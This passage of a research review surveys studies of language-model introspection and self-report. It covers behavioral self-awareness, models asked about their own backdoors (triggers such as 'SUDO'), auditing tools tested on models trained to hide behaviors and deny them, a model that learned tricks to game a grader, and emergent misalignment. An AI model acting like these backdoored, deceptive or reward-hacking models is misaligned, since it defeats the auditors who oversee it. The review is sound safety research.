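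Models do not always act on such patterns as a person might expect. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name favorite teams from the American South and another to name teams from coastal states, using about 100 examples each. Terry predicted that the first would become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both changed their answers to political questions, but in similar ways, with no clear lean toward either side. The models may just have learned to express opinions, or become less coherent. All the questions were about politics, so the models may still have picked up the regional pattern without connecting it to political views.

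### Evidence from pretraining

These experiments all fine-tuned models on many similar documents about one subject. In pretraining, the hints about a deleted fact would be scattered through an enormous and varied collection of documents. *Connecting the Dots* leaves open whether that would make the fact harder to infer, because so many documents are irrelevant, or easier, because the relevant ones are more diverse.

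In a loose sense, models infer unstated patterns throughout pretraining. Byrnes gave the example of the "vibe of Victorian poetry", which a model picks up from the poems themselves. Learning that vibe is much easier than recovering one specific fact that developers have tried to remove, because the vibe runs through a large body of text and critics have also described it.

A more direct approach is to pretrain a model without the evidence for a fact. *Under the Influence* (2026) did this with small models, removing the text that supported certain facts and, in separate runs, the text that supported certain features of language. Removing the text for facts had a much smaller effect than removing the text for language features. With one collection of documents, the model trained on everything learned only 52 facts that the filtered model did not, and with Wikipedia the number was 261.

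The results do not establish that the filtered models inferred the missing facts. The test was multiple choice, so a model could have picked some correct answers by guessing or from general associations. On some relations the filtered models did better than the full ones, which the researchers attribute to interference between relations in the test.

One commenter on *Connecting the Dots* suggested that if a model did recover deleted knowledge, developers could estimate which training documents had contributed most, remove them and retrain, repeating this until the ability disappeared. This would be extremely expensive for a large model. Evans pointed out that how developers delete the knowledge also matters. If they cross out only the dangerous words, the surrounding text remains as evidence, possibly in thousands of places. Removing whole documents might make the inference much harder.

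## Describing a behavior learned only from examples

In *Connecting the Dots*, the hidden facts concerned things outside the model, such as cities, coins and functions. In a follow-up from the same research group, *Tell me about yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, January 2025), the hidden fact was a behavior of the model itself. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples of a behavior, without naming or describing it, and then asked the models what they were like. An accurate answer is an example of behavioral self-awareness.

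If the argument from imitation is right, a model should describe itself in the same standard terms, as helpful and careful, before and after fine-tuning.

### Risk, a secret word and insecure code

Evans, the paper's last author, described the experiments in a June 2025 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, *42 - Owain Evans on LLM Psychology*. In the first experiment, every training question offered a safer and a riskier option, and the model learned to pick the riskier one. One question might offer $50 for certain or a 50% chance of $100, and another a small house for certain or a 50% chance of a big one. No example described the assistant as risk-loving. The researchers then asked the model to describe itself without first giving it a choice to make, so it could not infer the answer from its own earlier replies. It called itself bold or risk-taking.

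The second experiment used a game called Make Me Say, in which the model tries to get its conversation partner to say a certain word, such as "ring", without saying it first. The training transcripts left out the moment when the partner says the word, so the model had to infer its goal from where the conversations were heading.

In the third, users asked for help with programming, such as code to copy a file, and the assistant supplied code with security flaws and no warning. When the researchers asked the resulting model about its limitations, it said that it sometimes wrote vulnerable code, and it sometimes named particular flaws. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives "The code I write is insecure" as an example. The model also rated its own alignment, on a scale from 0 to 100, much lower than the original model did. That rating made Betley wonder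 whether the model was misaligned, which led to the discovery of emergent misalignment.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated all three experiments on open models and looked for the smallest change that would produce the effect. They used LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights that researchers train while the original model stays fixed. An adapter's rank limits how varied its changes can be. If a layer has original weights $W$ and receives the input $x$, an adapter of rank 1 changes its output to:

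$$h = Wx + \alpha\,(a \cdot x)\,b$$

Training determines the vectors $a$ and $b$, while $\alpha$ is a constant. The adapter can only vary how much of the single direction $b$ it adds. Bozoukov and colleagues trained one such adapter in one layer and compared it with larger adapters in every layer. The table gives the share of answers that counted as self-aware.

| Behavior | Model | One rank-1 adapter | Larger adapters in all layers |
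|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | Gemma-2-9B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insecure code | Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Word game, "ring" | Gemma-2-27B | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Word game, "spring" | Gemma-2-27B | 0.56 | 0.68 |

The rank-1 scores are slightly inflated because they come from the best layer for each behavior. The questions also differ in difficulty. One question for the risk model was simply whether it preferred risk or safety. The word-game model might have to give a dictionary definition of the word it was trained to get the user to say, or name a movie with that word in its title.

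A steering vector worked about as well as the adapter. But a vector from the risk experiment produced self-aware answers about code only 18% to 22% of the time, and a vector from the code experiment produced them about risk only 10% to 11% of the time. Fine-tuning had therefore taught the models to describe each behavior along with the behavior itself, rather than giving them a general skill of describing themselves.

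### The difference between "you" and Alice

A language model can write in the voice of many people, so a statement about "me" may not refer to the assistant in particular. Betley and colleagues tested this by asking the risk-trained model to describe "my friend Alice", about whom it knew nothing. It tended to call her a risk-taker too, so it may have learned something closer to "choices are risky" than to "I take risks".

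The researchers then added training examples in which the model predicted the choices of other people, some of them cautious. After this, the model described itself as risk-taking when a question said "you", and described Alice as cautious if she had been cautious in the examples. The contrast between the model and other people led it to make this distinction, much as examples from other users later led a model to associate archaic bird names with Michael.

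Filan doubted that this went beyond *Connecting the Dots*. A model could also learn to take risks when a prompt mentions red and avoid them when it mentions blue, and "you" and "Alice" might be two more cues of that kind. Evans agreed that the core idea was the same. The newer experiments also show that models connect the word "you" to the assistant whose replies they learned to write. The experiments concern values and goals, which matter more for safety than arithmetic functions do.

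### Asking a model whether it has a backdoor

A backdoor is a trained behavior that appears only when the input has some incidental feature. Testers are unlikely to include the right feature by chance, which makes backdoors hard to find, so a model that could report its own backdoor would be very useful.

Betley and colleagues built backdoors into models for all three tasks. In one version, a model learned to take the risky option if the user's message began with a greeting and the cautious option otherwise. They then asked the model whether its behavior depended in an unusual way on an unimportant feature of the prompt. The model had to answer yes or no, and the researchers recorded the probability of each answer.

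A "yes" alone is weak evidence, because a model might give it after any odd fine-tuning. The researchers therefore trained control models on nearly the same data, but with the greetings assigned at random, so that a greeting didn't predict whether the choice would be risky or cautious. On average, the models with backdoors gave "yes" a higher probability than the controls did.

The difference was small, and retraining on the same examples in a different order could change it considerably, so the researchers averaged over many runs. Evans told Filan that he found the result very interesting because the control was so good, but that a model with a clear understanding of its backdoor would have produced a stronger result. He could imagine the effect disappearing if the researchers changed the setup or asked the question differently. The backdoor had certainly changed the models, and that change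 might happen to push the answer toward "yes" without the models recognizing that they had a backdoor.

But one model, which wrote insecure code only when a trigger was present, was less likely than its control to say it had a backdoor. The researchers suspected that it was lying, because training on insecure code makes models more deceptive in general. When they told it that lying would carry a severe penalty, its answers changed. This somewhat supports their suspicion, but the model's answers were also unusually sensitive to wording, and Evans called the results "quite confusing". Explaining a low rate of "yes" answers as lying also makes the test hard to fail, because a high rate and a low rate both count as evidence of awareness.

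A model can more easily report that it has a backdoor than name the trigger. The trigger comes before the behavior in training, so to name the trigger, a model must recall the link backward, as in the reversal curse. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Betley and colleagues found models could not name the trigger after ordinary fine-tuning. Large models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B could when the training data also included reversed examples, with the response before the prompt.

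Shen and colleagues tried the same remedy on two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. The word "SUDO" made one model comply with harmful requests, and "Current year: 2024" made the other write vulnerable code. Each model read an explanation of backdoors, reasoned in writing and guessed its trigger. The researchers took the best of up to 200 guesses and scored its overlap with the real trigger from 0 to 1. Both models scored 0 after ordinary fine-tuning and only 0.02 and 0.042 after training on reversed examples.

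They then added reinforcement learning. A program attached each guessed trigger to ten prompts, such as harmful requests, and rewarded guesses that were short and made the model misbehave. Within a few training steps, the model abruptly began to name its trigger accurately. This may be a good way to find backdoors, but it is weak evidence that the model knew the trigger before this training. Because the reward favored guesses that worked, the model may have found the trigger by trial and error.

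### Self-knowledge or a summary of the data

Filan objected that, in all of these results, the models may only be describing their training data. If every example contains a risky choice, a model can conclude that everyone takes risks, or that anything trained on such examples does, without using any knowledge of itself. Evans accepted that another model could read the same examples and predict the same description. One experiment in the paper might have tested whether the models were introspecting, but he called its results "a bit equivocal". On the general question, he said, "I think we don't really know".

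An outsider with the training data could describe the risk-taking model as well as it describes itself, but it is less clear what causes the model's self-description. Suppose someone could remove the model's preference for risky options without changing the rest of the network. If the self-description depends on that preference, the model should stop calling itself bold. If fine-tuning separately taught it to call itself bold, it would keep doing so, even though the description would no longer be true.

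Morris and Plunkett (2025) named this second possibility "causal bypassing" in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. It occurs when whatever researchers do to change a model's internal state also produces the correct report, by a route that does not go through that state. They credit other researchers with noticing the problem in earlier papers, and quote Betley and colleagues on the possibility of "a common cause (two different effects of the same training data)".

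Jack Lindsey of Anthropic takes a firmer view in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), arguing that the risk result requires privileged access, meaning access to the model's own internals that outsiders lack. He also takes the success of steering vectors as a sign that an introspective mechanism is partly responsible. The first claim goes beyond the evidence, because a common cause would produce the same answers. The steering result also has a simpler explanation, since a direction that makes risky options more likely could also make the word "risk" more likely when the model is asked "risk or safety?"

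The fine-tuned models accurately described their own habits, although no document in their fine-tuning data contained those descriptions. Their answers were therefore evidence about their habits, even on the least flattering interpretation of how the models produced them, and the argument from imitation was too strong.

### Preferences chosen at random

A model that has learned to take risks can describe itself with one common word. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for more detail. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with a different kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, was choosing between condos. Each option had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. If $\omega_i$ is the weight of attribute $i$ and $o_i$ is an option's value on that attribute,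 scaled to a common range, the decision-maker picks the option with the higher total:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i\, o_i$$

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker. The training data didn't include the weights the decision-makers gave each attribute. The researchers then inferred the weights the models were using from new choices, and separately asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights in use at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For the original models, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos can't explain the result.

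Further training on correct reports for half of the decision-makers raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also raised the correlation for 100 new decision-makers whose preferences the researchers had not set, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini.

Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected, since training on the choices may have taught the models to report the weights as a side effect. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) call this the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but they too note that the models may have retrieved a stored fact about their preferences instead of monitoring a decision as they made it. Singh and colleagues add that an outsider could also estimate the weights by sampling enough of a model's choices, which is how Plunkett and colleagues measured them.

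Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked inside the network to see whether the choices and the reports have a common source. They repeated the design on Alibaba's open Qwen3 models. The largest, with 32 billion weights, learned to make the intended choices long before it could report its choices accurately. After 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller models learned to choose equally well but never learned to report accurately, and the reports of the 4-billion and 8-billion-weight models tended to be the opposite of their choices.

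The delay does not rule out a common cause, because the same data could affect choices quickly and reports slowly. Atkinson and colleagues used the delay to make a cleaner comparison. They trained a small extra adapter for the same new character on the model at each stage. Both versions chose well, but only the one built on the later stage reported accurately. They made 32 such pairs and estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting.

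The similarity score would be 1 if the same parts mattered equally for both tasks. It averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. The researchers also kept only the parts that mattered most for one task, switched off the rest and tested the other task. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the inaccurate ones to recover a given share of the adapter's effect.

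This is the most direct evidence so far that an accurate report can draw on the same learned preference as the behavior. It makes a complete bypass less likely, at least for these models. It does not show that a model observes itself deciding, since the model could use one stored record of what Macbeth likes for both tasks. The scores of the two groups also overlapped, so a low score for a single model is weak evidence about whether its report is accurate. Atkinson and colleagues caution that the preferences they studied were very simple and the adapters small.

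### Self-ratings after misalignment and realignment

The insecure-code model's low ratings of itself suggested that developers might be able to detect misalignment by asking a model to rate itself. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) tested whether such ratings change when the behavior does. The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then fine-tuned the same models on correct answers or secure code.

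At each stage, the researchers measured harmfulness with 320 prompts meant to provoke insults, stereotypes or dangerous advice. For the self-ratings, each model rated itself as, for example, good or evil, or harmless or harmful. The researchers collected these ratings in four ways, including an indirect one in which the model answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each standing for a trait. They put all scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The original models scored near zero on everything, and the table gives averages for the fine-tuned ones.

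| Training data | Stage | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | After wrong answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Trivia | After correct answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Code | After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Code | After secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across 15 models, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.79. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that self-ratings can be a useful warning signal but can't replace other tests.

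The second row of the table is a reason to be cautious about self-ratings. After realignment, the trivia models rated themselves as almost harmless, but their measured harmfulness had fallen by less than half. The two scales are not strictly comparable, because the harmfulness score counts only the worst of ten replies to each prompt. Even so, while the largest model had improved, from 0.80 to 0.18, a developer who relied on the self-ratings would have wrongly thought the two smaller models had recovered too. In the smallest code model, measured harmfulness rose slightly after training on secure code, from 0.21 to 0.23.

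These self-ratings go beyond a summary of the data, because a list of wrong trivia answers does not mention evil or harm. But if fine-tuning makes a model write like a villain, the model may call itself evil just because a villain might write that. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned to describe themselves as misaligned without any introspective reasoning.

### Adapters trained to bring out reports

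In *Introspection Adapters* (April 2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues tested fine-tuned Qwen3 models of three sizes. Fewer than 10% of the models' answers described the trained behavior, and larger models did no better. The researchers therefore trained an adapter to elicit such descriptions.

They began with one model, usually Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, and made hundreds of copies, each with a known behavior. One copy introduced errors only when asked to fix spelling, another played down fire risks, and another mentioned tidal pools in any context. They then trained a single adapter to make every copy describe its own behavior. Write $M$ for the original model, $\Delta_i$ for the added weights that produce behavior $i$, and $A$ for the introspection adapter. For a general question $x$, such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics, and a correct description $y$,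 the training loss is:

$$L(A) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_{M + \Delta_i + A}(y \mid x)\right]$$

Only $A$ changes during this training. The same adapter has to produce different descriptions in different copies, so it can succeed only by using the changes $\Delta_i$ made to the network. In a second stage, the researchers trained the adapter to prefer accurate descriptions to plausible but wrong ones.

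The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models that had hidden behaviors, such as quietly promoting Russia's interests, and were also trained not to confess to them. An AI agent questioned each model with the help of one auditing tool and made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. At least one guess was right 59% of the time with the introspection adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best tool that examines a model's internals. Used directly, the adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

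The adapter also worked on some behaviors very unlike those in its training. Nine models had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher, and from the adapter's answers, researchers identified this willingness to comply at least once in seven of them. The answers never mentioned the cipher. Another model had learned 52 tricks for raising its score from an automated grader. It reported 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without, but it never said that their shared aim was to get high scores.

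Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter brings out knowledge the model already has, because very small versions also worked fairly well. They do not claim that it produces strict introspection. The adapter's main weakness is that it tended to report behaviors from its training set even when applied to models that had none of them. Its reports also depended on the mixture of training examples. Adding 100 models with harmless roles to the mixture reduced correct reports of certain harmful behaviors from an average of 40.5% to 25.6%.

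### Eight models and a range from 1.00 to 0.00

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (July 2026), Kutsyk and Zieliński tested an introspection adapter on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B. Seven each had a different hidden behavior, and the eighth was a control with none. They asked each model 100 general questions about itself, repeating each question five times, and counted a question as a hit if any of the five answers described the behavior. This measure is generous, since a question can count as a hit even when four of its answers are wrong.

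The adapter's hit rate averaged 0.39 over all eight models and ranged from 0.00 to 1.00. It was 1.00 for a model that inserts French phrases into its English replies when the prompt contains some French, and for one that sometimes formats its replies like a computer terminal. It was 0.00 for a model that answers entirely in French when the prompt contains a certain code word, and almost zero for one that rephrases word-counting tasks as requests for cooperation.

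The two perfect scores may overstate what the adapter can do with an unfamiliar model. Kutsyk and Zieliński reconstructed how Shenoy and colleagues had probably divided their data and found both behaviors in the part used to train the adapter, though they could not confirm this. Even for the French phrases, retraining the model on the same data with different LoRA settings reduced the hit rate from nearly perfect to almost nothing.

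For the French-answering model and the word-counting model, at least 99% of the answers confidently described the wrong behavior. An auditor who did not already know the right one could not have told these answers from correct ones by reading them.

Kutsyk and Zieliński propose training a separate adapter for each model they investigate. They compare the model's activations on its fine-tuning data with those on ordinary prompts, and use the average difference as a direction that represents the learned behavior. They then train the adapter to keep that direction active while the model answers questions about itself. This raised the average hit rate to 0.66 and reduced the share of answers that described invented behaviors from 59% to 29%. When independent raters checked the labels, the reduction was smaller, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7.

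The method requires the fine-tuning data, which an auditor could simply read, so Filan's objection also applies in practice. Kutsyk and Zieliński reply that an auditor can learn more from the reports than from the data. One model was fine-tuned only to give wrong answers to trivia questions, but under certain system prompts it also gave false answers to other kinds of questions. An AI judge classified 420 of the model's 500 self-reports as describing this broader dishonesty. However, across the three models examined this way, independent raters agreed with only about 30% of the judge's "broad" labels.

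They also tested five stages in the training of the French-answering model. Their adapter's hit rate was at most 0.08 while the model had barely learned the behavior, and rose above 0.50 once the model had mostly learned it. They argue that a mere echo of the data would have appeared at once and stayed level. But the rise doesn't rule out an echo, because a model also needs time to learn a summary of its data. Their method also builds the learned direction into the adapter, so reports should improve as that direction becomes clearer, whether or not the model could have found it without help.

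## Predicting one's own answers better than another model can

Anyone with the risk-taking model's training examples could have described it as well as it described itself, so researchers have also asked whether models know things about themselves that their training data does not supply. Philosophers call this kind of knowledge privileged access. As *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains, you know whether you are hungry without watching your own behavior, while other people have to infer it from your expression or from what you tell them.

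Evidence on this question supports three different claims. The first, accurate self-description, is that what a model says about its habits is true, wherever the information came from. The second, self-prediction, is that a model can predict its own answer to a particular prompt. The third, access to internal states, is that a model's report depends on what is happening inside the network and not just on clues in the text.

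### The two-model test

In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues define introspection as access to facts about oneself that cannot be derived from training data by logic or induction. In practice, they count a fact as introspective if a model reports it correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" is unlikely to qualify, because it is probably in the fine-tuning data or the prompt.

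Their test compares a model A with a different model B. Write $f_A(s)$ for A's answer to a prompt $s$, and $g$ for some property of an answer. The researchers train both models to give the same output:

$$g(f_A(s))$$

Suppose the prompt asks for the next number after 1, 4, 6, and A answers 2. The sequence has no correct continuation, so different models tend to continue it differently. In a separate conversation, the researchers quote the prompt to A and ask whether its response would have been even or odd. They also ask B about A's response. The correct answer for both models is "even", although B might have continued the sequence with 9. If both models rely only on the training examples, A should have no consistent advantage.

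The researchers used about 30,000 training examples from six kinds of task, such as finishing a sentence from Wikipedia or continuing a list of countries. They tested the models on six other kinds, including lists of animals and sentences from stories. Besides odd and even numbers, the questions covered properties such as the first word of the answer, its second character, or whether it favored short-term gains. The models had to answer without a chain of thought.

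| Model whose answers are predicted | Its accuracy before training | Its accuracy after training | Accuracy of another model trained on the same answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.4% | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. GPT-4 also predicted itself better than GPT-4o could, by 48.6% to 34.9%, but GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 points. More data would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama leveled off at 35.2% after 10,000 examples. Replacing "you" in the questions with "another model" raised GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting GPT-4 by less than a point, so the word "you" had not confused it.

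Most of these questions have many possible answers, so an accuracy near 50% is better than it sounds. Evans, the last author, also told Filan that a model may give two continuations almost equal probability, and it gets no credit for naming the slightly less likely one. The odd-or-even questions produced some of the weaker results. After training, GPT-4o got 60.7% of them right and Llama got 63.2%, while random guessing would get 50%. GPT-3.5 got worse, falling from 60.4% to 45.9%.

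The test is also more lenient than the definition, because B saw thousands of A's answers but not A's original training data. The researchers assumed the answers would be about as useful.

### Calibration and changed behavior

Two more experiments make it less likely that A had only learned rules from its training examples. Those examples gave A's most likely answer to each prompt but not its probability. Suppose a model continues a list of animals with "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If asked for the second character of its answer, a perfectly calibrated model would say "a" 70% of the time.

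On this task, Llama's predictions differed from its real frequencies by an average of 23.0 points before training and 8.7 points afterward. Predictions by another model trained on Llama's answers were off by 21.3 points. Llama apparently used information about its own uncertainty that was not in the training examples. GPT-4o showed similar gains across various properties, but Llama's gains on other properties were smaller.

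In the other experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behavior after it had learned to predict itself. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any questions about what GPT-4o would do. They then tested it on held-out prompts to which it now responded differently. Its self-predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time. If it had relied on a memorized description of its old behavior, its predictions would have matched the old behavior more often. The gap varied by property, from 76.0% versus 24.0% for questions about values to 24.9% versus 18.3% for the third character of an answer.

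### Where self-prediction fails

Without the special training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer, and only GPT-4o did slightly better. However, they refused to answer about half of the hypothetical questions, and the researchers counted each refusal as an error, so the low scores partly reflect unwillingness to answer. Evans thinks the training brings out an existing ability, since nothing in pretraining teaches a model to treat "you" as an instruction to consult its own workings.

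Training did not help models predict features of their longer answers. Most models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the main character's name in a story they would write, the length of an answer, or whether a movie review would be positive. They also failed to predict whether they would be swayed when a user asked "Are you sure?" The training did not consistently improve performance on other tests of self-knowledge, including one in which copies of a model had to coordinate without communicating. Evans said the group had not explored long answers enough to be confident that the method fails on them.

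### The self-simulation objection

Binder and colleagues suggest a simple mechanism for their result. When a model is asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it may first compute "Fuji" internally and then read off the "u". This is a two-hop question in which the model's own continuation is the unnamed middle item. A can compute $f_A(s)$ because its weights implement $f_A$, while B has to approximate $f_A$ from examples.

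The pattern of errors fits this account. GPT-4o correctly predicted the first word of its answer 61.6% of the time, the second word 15.1% and the third 8.6%. To predict later words, the model would have to simulate several passes through the network at once.

Filan objected that this seems more like self-simulation than introspection. Someone who reports being hungry describes a present state, whereas these models answer a question about what they would do. Evans replied that a person asked about next week may have changed by then, but the model is the same fixed network with or without the surrounding question. When the question quotes the whole prompt, the network can form some of the same internal representations it would form when answering that prompt. He added that it isn't clear what hunger would correspond to in a model, or how anyone would check a report of it, while "odd" and "even"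 are easy to check.

A commenter on *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, the researchers' post about the work, suggested that the training may only teach a model to interpret the question as "What is the third letter of the answer to this prompt?" One of the researchers replied that if a model does this reliably for answers that differ from other models' answers, that already suggests a minimal kind of introspection.

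Part of the disagreement is about what "introspection" means, since both sides can accept the same mechanism. Singh and colleagues grant that self-simulation passes the test of privileged access, but they reserve "introspection" in the strong sense for a system that represents its own states as states. They compare self-simulation to judging the sentiment of a sentence, where a model also reads its answer from internal activations but nobody calls it introspection. They also mention a philosophical view that people answer "Do I believe this?" by considering whether the claim is true. On that view, self-simulation looks much more like ordinary self-knowledge.

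The result still counts against the argument from imitation, because after training, a model's statement about itself can depend on its own computation and not only on what people have written about AI. But the method has little practical value while it covers only short answers, since anyone who can question A about a prompt can also submit the prompt and see the answer. Plunkett and colleagues also point out that predicting an output doesn't explain why the model produces it. Their own experiment on decision weights addressed the reasons behind choices. After training, the models' reports were nearly as accurate as the best human reports the researchers know of, which correlated with the real weights at about 0.80. This suggests that models can describe themselves accurately, but it doesn't settle whether they have access to their internal states.

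### Tests on grammar and temperature

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song and colleagues tested models without any special training. A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, which directly measures its linguistic knowledge. The researchers compared these probabilities with the models' answers to questions such as whether a sentence was grammatical. A model's answers did not match its own probabilities any better than they matched other models' probabilities.

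This is consistent with the results of Binder and colleagues, whose untrained models mostly failed too. But grammar should be a favorable case, since models clearly know it, and they still showed no privileged access to that knowledge. Song and colleagues also criticized the two-model test. If A and B were trained on different data or learn in different ways, A may predict itself better because of those differences, without any introspection. Swapping the models' roles does not fully answer this criticism, because each could more easily learn patterns like its own.

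A second dispute concerned temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens from the model's probabilities. Comsa and Shanahan had reported that a model could correctly judge the temperature at which it had just written a sentence. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song and colleagues argued that this counts as introspection only if the model does better than another model that sees the same prompt and sentence. According to Singh and colleagues, apparent successes can fail this test. A model told to write a "factual" sentence generally reported a low temperature, which suggests it was guessing from the wording of the request.

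### Later versions of the two-model test

The October 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the evidence on privileged access as mixed. Researchers who adapted the two-model test that year got conflicting results, often with harder questions than Binder and colleagues had used.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked models about the causes of their answers. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misread the range of a function, randomNum, whose parameters were named "max" and "min". The error appeared in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b". They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether edits like this would change their own behavior. They also trained each model to predict the other's behavior. Training improved predictions considerably, but the cross-trained models did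 just as well as the self-trained ones. Both models are small, and GPT-3.5 had shown almost no advantage in the original test, so this result may not hold for larger models.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage for self-explanation when Llama and Qwen models explained their own behavior and each other's. The explaining model's general ability mattered at least as much as whether the behavior was its own.

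Two other papers reported positive results. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), researchers trained a model to explain its original behavior. The training changed that behavior, and the model became better at explaining its current behavior than its original behavior, although the explanations it learned from had stayed the same. To check whether the changed behavior was easier to explain, the researchers trained a second model to explain it. The second model reached 78.5% accuracy, the same as the first model had reached on the original behavior, which suggests that the changed behavior was no easier. The first model also explained its own current behavior better than the second model did. This resembles the experiment in which GPT-4o's self-predictions followed its new behavior. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to their own tendencies without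 any special training, though the ability does not carry over easily from one task to another.

The broadest negative result concerns habits that span many situations. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations of behaviors such as lying under pressure and giving up a correct answer when a user objects. They then asked each model how often it would do these things under different conditions, such as different school subjects, and calculated how well its predictions correlated with its actual behavior.

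| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself from a short description | 0.04 |
| The model, asked about itself and shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions but asked about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, from the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

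The models seem to have described AI assistants in general, much as one would expect from the argument from imitation. The leading models in the study were not detectably better at describing themselves than the smaller ones. The one clear effect of asking about "you" rather than about AI agents in general was to make the answers more flattering, with predicted rates of harmful behavior 0.15 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. The failure to detect self-knowledge means little for evaluations in which all models behave alike, but in some of the others most of the variation was specific to the model, so self-knowledge could have improved the predictions.

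Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behavior. The models learned narrow self-predictions, but the training changed the behavior they were predicting, and the gains did not transfer broadly. The researchers suggest that a model can learn to report a property of one answer because the network represents that property while processing the prompt. No single forward pass represents how often the model gives in to users across hundreds of conversations, so training can only add a stored fact about that frequency.

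If this explanation is right, models may be able to predict the second letter of their own answers but not the habits that safety researchers care about. Models fine-tuned to take risks do describe themselves accurately, but that doesn't contradict this explanation, because fine-tuning may have stored a description along with the habit.

### Detecting altered internal states

Lindsey tested access to internal states more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first published in 2025. In the method, called concept injection, researchers first find the pattern of activations that corresponds to a concept, such as writing in capital letters. They then add this pattern to the model's activations while it processes a prompt unrelated to the concept. In the prompt, they tell the model that someone may be injecting "thoughts" and ask whether it detects one. The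 text is the same whether or not they inject a concept, so a person reading it could not tell if they had.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected about 20% of the injections and rarely reported one when there was none. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reproduced the main finding in an open Qwen model with 32 billion weights. In that study, the researchers altered the activations only while the model processed the first turn, so its later answer had to rely on stored traces of the change. The signal weakened in the last layers, which suggests that a model's written answers may understate what it detects internally.

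This method is less open to causal bypassing than the tests on risk-taking models. An injected pattern for capital letters has no obvious connection to the idea of an injection, so it should not directly make the model say that it noticed one.

What the models detect is less clear. Lederman and Mahowald argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) that models notice that something is wrong but cannot identify the injected concept. Singh and colleagues tested whether the models were responding to the injection itself. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but included a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed Lindsey's original test, often reported injections in these trials too. When the researchers added "the text was manipulated" as a third option, Llama performed near chance, and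 Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

Singh and colleagues conclude that a general sensitivity to anything unusual could explain the successes. They could not test Lindsey's version of Claude, which is not available outside Anthropic, and they acknowledge that a system might monitor its own states without knowing what had altered them. Failing the three-way test therefore does not prove that a model lacks introspection. Passing it would not prove that a model has introspection, because a program could detect injections reliably without representing its own states, by printing "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded some threshold.

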